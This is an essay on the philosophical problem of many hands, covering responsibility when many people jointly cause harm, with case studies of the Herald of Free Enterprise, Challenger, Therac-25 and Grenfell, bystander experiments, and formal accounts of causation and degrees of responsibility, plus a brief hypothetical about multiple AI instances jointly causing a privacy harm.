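# The problem of many hands: responsibility and prohibition when many agents jointly cause harm

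## What the problem of many hands is

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. It arises wherever a decision or a piece of work passes through many people, as in governments, companies and engineering projects. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about officials of the modern state. Philosophers and engineers have since applied the idea far more widely, including to the loss of a British car ferry.

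### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its inner and outer bow doors fully open. As it gathered speed, water flooded the vehicle deck, and the ship lost stability and capsized just outside the harbour. Rescuers saved about 350 people. The British government's summary of the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193; the official inquiry had confirmed 188 deaths.

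Mr Justice Sheen led that inquiry with four assessors. Paul Channon, the transport secretary, presented the findings to the House of Commons on 24 July. Hansard (1987), the record of parliamentary debates, contains the exchange that followed. The court found the master, the chief officer, the assistant bosun and the company, Townsend Car Ferries, jointly at fault. It found the company at fault "at all levels of management". Managers had failed to give clear orders about the officers' duties on the Zeebrugge run. They had also paid too little attention to a suggestion to fit warning lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were open, which would have cost very little.

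The court suspended the master's certificate for one year and the chief officer's for two. Those were the only personal penalties Channon announced. The court held that sailing with the bow doors open was not a statutory offence, and a later manslaughter prosecution failed.

Peter Snape, speaking for the opposition, called even the suspensions deplorable. He said the two men had followed arrangements that management had condoned or approved. The ship had sailed with three officers instead of the usual four, which left the chief officer with one job at the bow doors and another on the bridge. Under the ship's rules, the captain was to assume that the doors were closed unless someone reported otherwise. The managers on shore could add that they had never told anyone to leave a door open. All of these defences have weaknesses, and the court plainly did not accept them as full excuses. But they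 are strong enough that no single person's fault seems anywhere near proportionate to 193 deaths.

### Difficult, or impossible?

Thompson, who named the problem, observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is "difficult even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for the result. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the original essay, Thompson (2004) complains that writers on political ethics had pictured a leader gathering the facts and deciding alone. When many officials were involved, the usual approaches were to hold responsible either whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or the organisation as a whole. Thompson rejected both and did not think that the problem normally leaves nobody responsible. The essay argues that personal responsibility survives in more cases than either approach suggests.

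Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors later gave a stricter definition, in which the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any individual in it responsible. This excludes a flood that nobody could have prevented, because no collective is responsible, and a fraud that one director planned and the staff unwittingly carried out, because the director is responsible. The cases that remain are responsibility gaps, harmful outcomes for which no individual can properly answer. The companion material to an engineering textbook, Oxford University Press' *The problem of many hands*, has a looser definition, in which it is difficult or impossible to assign some responsibility to *each* member of the group. That could be true of a team in which two members are clearly to blame and the other eight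 are not.

The ferry disaster is clearly an example of the problem under Thompson's definition, but not under the stricter one if the court was right that three named people were at fault. At most, one could say that their faults, and those of the managers, were not serious enough to match the harm that resulted.

The phrase "difficult to identify who is responsible" is also ambiguous. It can mean that someone is responsible but we cannot find out who, or that no individual is responsible. Van Hees addresses the first case in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, where evidence is scarce and expensive to gather. As a remedy, van Hees looks for a mechanism, in the economist's sense of a set of rules under which people find it worthwhile to reveal what they know. The second case arises in the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit, who uses the Herald as an illustration and has argued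 that a collective agent can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, report this as the "problem of no hands" and think Pettit reaches his conclusion too quickly. In their view, such shortfalls arise mainly from the method philosophers have used to look for responsible individuals.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a complete film of what everyone did, knew and could have done. If watching it would settle who was responsible, the problem was only a lack of evidence, which better records or a more thorough inquiry would fix. If viewers still found no one responsible, more evidence would not help. The Herald inquiry came reasonably close to providing such a complete record. Within five months it had established who had failed to do what, and people were still dissatisfied. Missing information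 is therefore not the main reason the ferry case remains puzzling.

### What it takes to be responsible

Philosophers usually require four conditions before they hold a person responsible for a harm. The person must be an agent, someone able to act for reasons. Their act or omission must have helped cause the harm. They must have known what they were doing, or have been in a position to know. They must also have been able to do otherwise. The last two conditions go back to Aristotle, who asked whether someone acted voluntarily and with awareness. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) draws on the same conditions and examines how a large organisation makes each harder to meet.

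The first difficulty is establishing causation. Under the ordinary test, a person's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose either of two officials can approve a dangerous permit with a single signature, and both sign. The permit would still have been approved if only one of them had signed, so neither official's act counts as a cause. Each can plead that someone else would have done it anyway. Thompson notes that this excuse is more often true in organisations than in private life, because staff are interchangeable there. He also notes that it undermines itself, because it relies on another person who would have been responsible, and that person can make the same excuse, as can the next, until nobody is left to point to. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré repair the test by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had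 no other sufficient act been present, which makes both signatures causes.

Describing the outcome more narrowly also helps. Almost anyone connected with the Herald can point to someone else when asked who caused 193 deaths, but far fewer people could have decided that the bridge did not need warning lights.

When work is divided up, each person knows only one part of it and trusts that the others are in order. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and sets a fairly low bar for negligence. An executive can be negligent without having foreseen that a particular subordinate would skip a particular check, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. Such mistakes are likely when a company gives its staff strong incentives to finish quickly. By that standard, the ferry company's managers have a weak excuse, because people had raised the matter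 of the doors with them.

Responsibility also depends on the ability to do otherwise. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that other people, or circumstances, fixed their options. Aristotle's example was a sea captain in a storm who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Thompson argues that people with narrow options are still responsible, but the content of their responsibility changes, so one has to say what they could realistically have done. On this account, ability and knowledge come in degrees, whereas causation only sets a threshold. The chief officer with two posts to fill could presumably have stayed at the doors, but only by being absent from the bridge. That was a real alternative but a bad one, so it is reasonable to blame someone less for not taking it.

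Every member of the crew and every manager was an agent, but each did only part of what was done, and only the group could be the agent of the whole. One of the main disputes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* is whether a group must meet the same stringent conditions for agency as a person, and above all whether it can have intentions.

Even after rejecting most of the excuses, Thompson concedes that the enormity of the outcome exceeds the total blame that individuals deserve. This is intuitively right about the Herald, but it relies on the assumption, which one can question, that the blame for the parts ought to add up to the harm. In an earlier essay, Thompson ranks officials as more or less responsible but does not divide responsibility into shares the way a court divides compensation. If blame does not come in shares, a dozen people can each be slightly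 to blame for a catastrophe without any blame being unaccounted for. There is still a practical worry, because penalties that fit small faults may do little to deter large disasters.

### Blame, duty and liability

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame", but it has other meanings, and a case that is hopeless under one can be straightforward under another. The broadest distinction is between backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should answer for what happened, and forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who must ensure that something does or does not happen. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes a version of the many-hands problem for each. In the backward-looking version, something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible. In the forward-looking version, a goal such as reducing poverty or global warming requires collective action,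 and it is unclear whose job that is.

Van de Poel, Royakkers, Zwart and their co-authors divide these further. Looking back, a person may be blameworthy, accountable (obliged to explain what happened), or liable (obliged to pay or put things right). Looking forward, a person may have an obligation to bring about some outcome, or may have the virtue of taking on such obligations willingly and with judgment. The aftermath of the Herald shows that one kind of responsibility can exist without another. By July 1987 the company had a new top management, which had to account for a disaster it had not caused and to prevent another. The court could find fault throughout the company but no statutory offence, because moral fault and legal liability have different tests. Liability also doesn't require blame. As Thompson points out, a state can fine an organisation without first settling whether it is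 a moral agent, although its members will bear the cost.

The conditions for responsibility may also depend on which kind of responsibility is meant. People commonly assume that responsibility requires control, and van de Poel and Sand raise the possibility that blame, accountability and forward-looking responsibility each require a different kind. For example, someone may be well placed to prevent a future disaster even if they could not have prevented the last one.

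Thompson thinks investigators should ask which individuals erred even when the aim is only to prevent future harm, because otherwise they cannot separate individual errors from defects in the structure. Thompson therefore criticizes the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which announced that it would identify lessons without assigning individual blame. Thompson proposes examining the past for both individual and structural mistakes, then naming particular people to oversee the structure from now on. If they neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to blame, however many hands produced the harm, though Thompson admits that appointing overseers adds to the number of people involved.

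### Prohibitions and single agents

The most direct way to stop a harm is to forbid it. A prohibition rules out an act altogether instead of weighing its harms against its benefits. Philosophers also call such a rule a "side constraint", Robert Nozick's term, because it limits how people may pursue their goals and is not itself a goal. Someone who wants as few murders as possible might commit one to prevent two, but a prohibition on murder forbids this because it applies to each person's own conduct, not to the total number of murders.

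A prohibition normally addresses one agent's own acts, so the agent can always comply by refraining, whatever anyone else does. The agent can tell beforehand what would count as a breach, and others can tell afterwards who committed it. A rule against a joint harm, which several agents produce together and none produces alone, has none of these advantages. For example, a rule against being one of the causes of a capsize gives a deckhand very little guidance.

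Channon responded to the Herald disaster by proposing to make it a crime to go to sea with the bow doors open. This would ban a combination of two things that are harmless separately. Vehicles have to drive through the open doors at the quay, and ferries routinely leave the quay. To obey the ban, somebody has to know both that the doors are open and that the ship is about to leave, but on the Herald the officer giving the order to sail could not see the doors. Channon also proposed to make indicator lights and television monitors on the bridge compulsory. The lights would let one person, the master, know enough to obey the ban.

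AI systems may offer no such bridge. A developer can run thousands of instances of one model, each a separate copy with its own context and task, and give them all the same prohibitions. Suppose that no instance may publish a named person's medical diagnosis. One instance publishes a hospital's records without names, but with dates of birth and postcodes. Another, working for a different client, publishes a list of residents with their names, dates of birth and postcodes. Anyone who matches the two files can read the diagnoses of named people, although neither instance broke the rule. Neither knew of the other's task, and it is doubtful whether an instance can be responsible at all.

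*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gaps people attribute to AI are cases of one of two older problems, many hands or collective agency. If that is correct, the theory developed for ministries and ferries should also apply to AI. The developer would still have to decide, before any harm occurs, whether the prohibition covers only what each AI instance does or also what all of them do together. If it also covers what they do together, the developer would have to decide which instance must act differently.

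## How acceptable steps add up to disaster in organisations

Each of the two AI instances that together exposed patients' diagnoses did something acceptable, and neither could see what the other was doing. The same problem arises in human organisations in several ways. They divide knowledge, so different people hold the facts that together would amount to a warning. They define tasks narrowly, so everyone can do their own job properly while nobody has the job of checking that the parts fit together. Standards also drift, because people compare each new decision with the last one instead of with the original standard, and small allowances add up to a large one.

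People also rely on someone else's check, as the captain of the Herald of Free Enterprise did when he took silence to mean that the bow doors were closed. Extra checks can make things worse. Suppose an inspector working alone catches 90% of faults. Two such inspectors, working independently, would miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 60%, together they miss 16%, more than the 10% that one inspector working alone would miss.

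### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the secondary ring backing up the primary. At first, neither Thiokol nor NASA, the US space agency, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reviewed the records flight by flight and found that they had given up this expectation in stages.

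| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The secondary ring might not seal once pressure in the motor rose | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Two more primary rings had eroded | Accepted some erosion, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
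| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed a primary ring and heat had reached a secondary one | Accepted the risk for the next flight |
| June 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |

Managers decided several times that the next flight would be about as safe as the last, but nobody in this sequence decided that a shuttle could fly with seals that did not work. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, only about 5% less than the 0.095 inches that a ring had survived in the laboratory. Later tests raised the survivable figure to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the Commission that this was about two and a half times the worst erosion seen on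 a joint between segments. His arithmetic was roughly right, but he was comparing the limit with the worst damage so far rather than the worst that engineers thought possible.

One of the precautions also made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check for leaks. They raised the pressure over time because the putty that protected the rings could hide a bad seal at low pressure. But at higher pressure, the air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could then jet through the holes onto the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had shown a problem in a joint between segments. After the test pressure there rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the flights did. Both Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but accepted it because they reasonably wanted to be sure that the rings could seal.

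Information about the problem was lost as it moved up the organisation. Thiokol reported to Marshall, which reported through another NASA centre to headquarters. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall identified low temperature as a concern. The version that reached headquarters was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Later that year Thiokol tested how well the rubber rings sprang back when the metal around them moved. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

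The booster joint that failed was at 31°F when Challenger took off. The night before, managers looked at the temperatures of only those earlier flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no pattern. Among all earlier flights, three of the 20 at 66°F or above had shown damage, as had all four at 63°F or below. Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, but its management reversed the advice over its engineers' objections. The officials who made the final decision knew about neither the original advice nor the objections, and the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

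Even the launch constraint, which existed to force people to look at the problem, was overlooked. In December 1985 an engineer at Thiokol, Brian Russell, wrote a memo proposing to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, though work on a fix had barely begun. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal, but the staff who ran the tracking system still marked the problem as closed five days before the launch. So the quality representative at the flight review, whose job was to check that the review dealt with every open problem, received no alert about it. Each of these people relied on a record that someone else was supposed to keep accurate.

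### How deviance became normal

After ten years of work on the documents, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that people mostly followed NASA's own procedures for dealing with risk. Vaughan rejects the explanation that managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, knowingly risked the crew's lives. When a flight produced an unexpected result, engineers investigated it, found a cause, and either fixed it or showed that there was still a safety margin. They then recorded the risk as acceptable, and the next unexpected result had only to be no worse than what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this gradual process, in which people come to treat an anomaly as normal, the "normalization of deviance".

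Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way layers of administration kept information apart, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history. The same volume applies the idea of normalised deviance to the shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had also struck shuttles on earlier flights, and they had returned. The pattern recurred with different people and a different part of the vehicle, which suggests that the explanation does not depend on the particular managers of 1986.

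A run of safe returns is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to accept the risk because the shuttle kept returning. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Challenger's last mission was the programme's 25th. A vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of destruction on every flight would still have about a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely (0.96^24).

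Most contributions up to 1984 were arguably defensible, though Marshall's engineers had called the joint design unacceptable as early as 1977. What managers did from the summer of 1985 is much harder to defend. The erosion of 0.171 inches was nearly twice what the calculation allowed. Mulloy answered that the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and that a stronger leak check would now catch any ring that could not. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that a failed analysis of one joint should have made the analysis of the others suspect. There were also plain warnings. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice president that a failure could kill people, and in October a colleague, Robert Ebeling, opened a memo with the word "HELP!"

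*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, records the Commission's view that the managers in charge of the boosters at both organisations either knew how dangerous the joints were or should have known. This is compatible with most of what Vaughan says. Explaining why people stopped noticing a danger doesn't show that they couldn't have noticed it, and under Thompson's test for negligence the managers probably should have.

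Their fault explains much of the disaster, but there was also too much distance between those who knew and those who decided. Ebeling thought that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When a commissioner asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." No single manager had created that distance, and a more cautious manager in Mulloy's place would have only partly reduced it.

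### The Therac-25 overdoses

At NASA, many people each knew part of a single problem. Hospitals using the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), encountered the same problem with the machine one at a time, each apparently for the first time. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) called these the most serious computer-related accidents up to that time, at least outside the military.

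The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it. Because the machine was still adjusting its magnets, the program did not register the correction, and the strong beam fired with no target in the way. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The operator pressed the key to continue, as operators often did after the machine's frequent minor faults. The patient should have received a radiation dose of 180 rads, but later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

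AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had the same programming error but hurt no one, because separate hardware devices blocked the beam whenever the settings did not match. For the Therac-25, AECL reused parts of the older software and left out most of the hardware protection. Each choice looks fairly reasonable alone, since the software had years of apparently safe use behind it and the hardware seemed to duplicate what a computer could do. Together, they kept the error and removed the only thing that had made it harmless. AECL's first safety analysis missed this because it left out the software, according to the university course page *The Therac-25 Incidents*. When patients began to suffer injuries, investigators assumed that the hardware was at fault and examined nothing else.

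The hospital in Yakima, Washington, shows how little each user could learn alone. AECL had modified the machine there in September 1985 after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. That December a woman developed reddened skin in parallel stripes after a treatment, and the hospital went on treating her with the same machine. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction at Yakima until people understood the later accidents. AECL was better placed than any hospital to compare all the cases, which would have made a pattern much easier to see.

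In a 1996 essay on why computing makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example. She describes four barriers, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, have since revisited for machine learning. One is many hands, since whole teams and companies produce software. Another is the belief that bugs are unavoidable, which lets developers treat any particular error as bad luck. A third is that people blame the computer as though it were a moral agent, which takes attention away from those who built it and chose to rely on it. The fourth is that companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for what it does.

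Of these, only many hands depends on the number of contributors. A programmer working alone could still say that bugs are inevitable or blame the computer. Both excuses are weak in this case. A manufacturer that believes bugs are inevitable has good reason to keep the hardware that makes them harmless. Leveson and Turner observe that coding errors cause few computer-related accidents. Most come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody thought to provide for, and people decide what the requirements are.

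The claim that every contribution was defensible therefore fails for AECL. An abstract of Leveson and Turner's article attributes the overdoses mainly to the software errors and to the manufacturer's failure to follow proper software engineering practice. The claim is more plausible for the operators, who could not have known what the error message meant, and fairly plausible for the hospitals. It is less clear whether particular people inside AECL were to blame. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how the company developed and tested the software. The uncertainty about individual blame may only reflect this lack of evidence. A full inquiry might have named two or three engineers and managers whose faults explained most of what went wrong.

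### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and insulation that contractors had added in a recent refurbishment. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024 and traced the failings back over many years.

The refurbishment involved an architect, a main contractor, a specialist cladding firm, a fire safety consultant and the local council's building inspectors. Any of them could have asked whether the materials on the walls would burn. The inquiry found that those who chose the materials each thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety. The fire consultant, Exova, wrote in 2013 that the planned changes would not make fire more likely to spread over the outside of the building, and that a later version of its report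 would confirm this. It never produced that version, and the others went ahead without it.

This resembles the Herald or Challenger, but the findings of fault were much harsher. The inquiry's chairman, Martin Moore-Bick, said that all the organisations it criticised had contributed, most of them through incompetence and some through "dishonesty and greed", the architecture magazine Dezeen reported. The inquiry held that three manufacturers of cladding and insulation, Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan, had engaged in systemic dishonesty. Firms that trusted their false safety claims therefore have an excuse that is not open to firms that never checked. The excuse is only partial, because a competent architect or consultant would not have taken the claims on trust.

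Several of the contributions to the Grenfell fire were therefore indefensible, and the case doesn't meet the stricter definition of the problem of many hands. The difficulty is matching so much fault to particular people. The Metropolitan Police said in *Met investigation into Grenfell Tower fire on track* that detectives had examined the roles of 15,000 people and 700 organisations. In September 2026 they passed files on 54 people and 20 companies to prosecutors, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. The possible offences range from fraud to manslaughter. Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026) reports that prosecutors have committed to decide on charges before June 2027, ten years after the fire.

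Individual fault does not explain why so many failures coincided at Grenfell, where 72 people died. Incompetent architects and careless consultants are common enough, but most do not cause disasters on that scale because someone later in the process catches their mistakes. At Grenfell, everyone in the process was counting on someone else to do so. The resulting harm was far larger than any one firm's incompetence would normally produce, and Thompson noticed much the same mismatch in government.

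### Two experiments on people in groups

Experiments can come closer to showing how much the presence of other people changes what someone does than accident reports, which can't show it because nobody can rerun the Challenger launch with one engineer in charge of everything. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to do less to prevent a harm than each would do alone. Researchers have since looked for it in teams of AI agents as well.

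In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student believed there were one, two or five other participants, but all the other voices were recordings. Early on, one recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he seemed to have one, stammering and asking for help. Darley and Latané measured whether and how quickly the student left the room to get help.

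Of the students who thought they were alone with the victim, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% when they thought one other person could hear it, and 31% when they thought four others could. The average delay rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the trend is large.

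If five real bystanders each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them acted would be about 84%. With two bystanders at 62% each, it would be about 86%. The victim would be no safer with five people listening than with one, because the drop in each person's chance of acting would almost exactly cancel the help the extra people added. Engineers who add a second or third check to a process usually hope to make it much safer.

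The students who stayed in their rooms seemed concerned. Many had trembling hands, and when the experimenter came in they often asked whether the victim was all right. They could not see what the others were doing, so they could suppose that someone had already gone to help. An engineer who assumes that a problem is on somebody else's list is in a similar position. The comparison is limited because the students were strangers with no assigned duties, whereas Challenger's engineers had jobs, deadlines and a formal procedure for raising concerns. Assigned duties should weaken the tendency to leave action to others, but they evidently did not remove it at Grenfell, where the firms disagreed about whose duty it was.

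In the seizure experiment people failed to prevent a harm. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested whether being in a group also makes people readier to cause one. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), they offered subjects money for agreeing to have a mouse killed. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. All eight mice died if even one member agreed, but only those who agreed were paid.

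In the group, a subject's choice matters only if all seven others refuse. If each of them has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven do is 1 in 128. If each has a 90% chance, it is just under 48%. A subject can therefore think, often correctly, that the mice will die anyway and that refusing would only lose them the money. A significantly larger share of subjects agreed to the killing in the groups than alone, and their beliefs about whether their choice would be decisive were a main reason for the difference.

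This is a purer test of the excuse "someone else would have done it anyway" than any of the accidents, because the subjects knew exactly what harm they were agreeing to, so ignorance can't explain their choices. It also suggests that many people object to killing a mouse partly because the mouse ends up dead, since anyone who thought it wrong to take part whatever the others did would refuse in both conditions. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, where the harm was to a charity instead of mice, and the effect grew when they repeated the task with the same people.

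## When one contributor among many is responsible

In the experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech, subjects decided in groups of eight whether to have mice killed, and those who agreed could often truthfully say that the mice would have died anyway. People in companies and governments say much the same about joint harms, and Thompson thinks we excuse most of these people too easily. On what he calls the individualist approach, much of the problem of many hands disappears once someone examines each excuse separately.

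Thompson objects that blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, as either equally to blame or not to blame at all. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of old student notes on the 1980 article, gives a counterexample: an official who protested against a bad decision is less to blame for it than one who went along. Punishing both, or neither, also gives officials less reason to protest.

### Thompson's replies to the excuses

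Suppose a company wants an engineer to sign a false safety certificate, and three of its engineers are willing. Ana signs. She says that if she had refused, Ben would have signed instead. But Ben could have said the same about Cleo, and Cleo about Ana. If the excuse works for Ana, it would have worked for whoever signed, so the company can get its certificate without anyone being responsible, as long as it employs more than one willing engineer.

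This proves only that anyone who accepts the excuse must accept a great many responsibility gaps, and someone who already believes in such gaps may not mind. But the excuse is also self-defeating, as Thompson noted, because by Ana's reasoning Ben would not have been responsible either.

"Someone else would have done worse" is a different plea. According to the student notes, Thompson thinks it might succeed for Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep it from someone who would have done more harm. This plea is a justification, because the official is claiming that staying reduced the harm. It therefore requires evidence about what the replacement would have done and what the official did with the position. Ana has no such evidence, since Ben's signature would have been exactly as bad as hers.

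Officials also say that something was not their job. According to Wikisum, Thompson accepts this excuse if the office really was far removed from the events. He is less ready to accept it from advisers, whose blame depends on how much influence they had. Thiokol's managers were formally only advising NASA about the Challenger launch, but their advice strongly influenced the decision, so their excuse is weak.

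Ignorance does not excuse a contributor who was negligent. Thompson thinks the standard for negligence should depend partly on how much is at stake and on whether blame would deter people. So the head of an oil company has to find out more about what subordinates are doing than the head of a stationery firm does. Ignorance is still sometimes a valid excuse, as it is for the Therac-25 operators.

"I had no choice" is usually not a sufficient excuse either, because even people with few options can choose among them. American regulators, for instance, may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety in return. The excuse is much stronger when every alternative was terrible. Braham and van Hees describe a driver who hands over a car at gunpoint, knowing that the thief will use it in a bank robbery. The driver could have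 refused, but nobody could reasonably demand that.

They also point out that whether a contributor is responsible can depend on how far back we look. A committee member who voted against a harmful decision looks innocent if we consider only the vote. But the member's choice to join the committee starts to matter if it could not have met without them and they knew what it was likely to decide.

### Causing an outcome without deciding it

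Thompson's reply to Ana would be more convincing with an account of causation that explains why her signature counts even though it made no difference to whether the company got its certificate. The usual account is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from Hart and Honoré's work. Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present, and the set was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been without the act.

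Ana's signature passes the test because it was sufficient together with the company's rules about certificates, and the rules alone were not. Ben's willingness to sign doesn't affect this, because he never signed.

The test also works when more people act than the outcome requires. In an example from Braham and van Hees, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger. Any two of them could have lifted it, so no single walker's help was necessary. But no walker could have lifted it alone, so each was a necessary member of a pair that was strong enough. All three therefore helped to cause the rescue.

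Suppose that a board of 11 directors, where six votes are enough to pass a motion, votes 7–4 to sell a product it knows to be dangerous. None of the seven was decisive, since the motion would still have passed 6–5 if any one of them had voted against it. But any six of their votes were sufficient, and five would not have been, so each vote in a set of six was necessary for that set to be sufficient. Each of the seven belongs to some such set, so all seven are causes of the decision, while the four who voted against it are not. The same reasoning makes every director a cause of an 11–0 decision, even though five of them could have changed their minds without stopping it.

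The NESS test has trouble with conditional plans. Braham and van Hees imagine one assassin who can poison a victim in the morning and another who will shoot the victim in the afternoon, but only if the first has not used the poison. The first assassin uses it, so the second never fires. The second assassin's plan was still sufficient for the death, whatever the first did, so the test counts it as a cause. The remedy is to apply the test to what people did, not to what they planned. An employee who was ready to do something harmful but never had to therefore did not cause the harm, though one can still criticise the readiness.

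A more serious problem is that too many people pass the test. If a neighbour promises to water your plant and forgets, the plant dies partly because the neighbour didn't water it. But it would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so her omission passes the test too. Braham and van Hees exclude her by deciding beforehand whose conduct to examine, and they admit that this relies on prior moral expectations. Thompson, borrowing from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, similarly distinguishes being one of the causes from being the person we cite as *the* cause. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, we can reasonably cite that neglect as one of the main causes.

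A person who is a cause of a harm is responsible for it only if they could also have acted otherwise. The individualist has to decide what "otherwise" means. Suppose two snipers fire at the same victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim but could have avoided being one of the causes of the death, and Braham and van Hees hold that this is enough. Their later paper *Voids or Fragmentation* expresses the idea in terms of probability: a responsible person had some alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

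I don't expect this to persuade everybody. Someone who cares only about whether the victim lives will point out that the first sniper's refusal would have achieved nothing. The individualist also needs the premise that it matters whether the death is partly one's own doing. Most people seem to accept that premise about snipers, but the subjects who were more willing to kill mice when acting in a group apparently gave it less weight.

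### Measuring how close each person came

The NESS test treats a director in the majority of an 11–0 vote the same as one in the majority of a 6–5 vote, although the second could have stopped the decision alone. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish the two by their degree of responsibility. This is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's act decisive. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

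In a 6–5 vote, any member of the majority can reverse the result by switching. No one else has to switch, so *k* = 0 and each majority voter has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others have to switch before one more voter can reverse the result by switching, so *k* = 5 and each of the 11 voters has a degree of 1/6. People who voted for the losing side have a degree of 0.

| Vote | Other changes needed (*k*) | Degree for each majority voter | Total for the majority |
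|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | about 1.83 |

The totals show that degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed quantity. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which restates the definition, warns that the degree lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a probability. Reading 1/6 as a sixth of the guilt, or using it to divide compensation, would be a mistake.

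It would also be odd to treat the number as a measure of guilt. In a 1001–0 vote each voter has a degree of responsibility of only 1/501, so a conspirator could lower the number almost to zero by recruiting accomplices the plan didn't need. Chockler and Halpern say that their definition deliberately leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally. President Truman was partly responsible in their sense for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging his decision also requires asking what else he could have done, and with what results.

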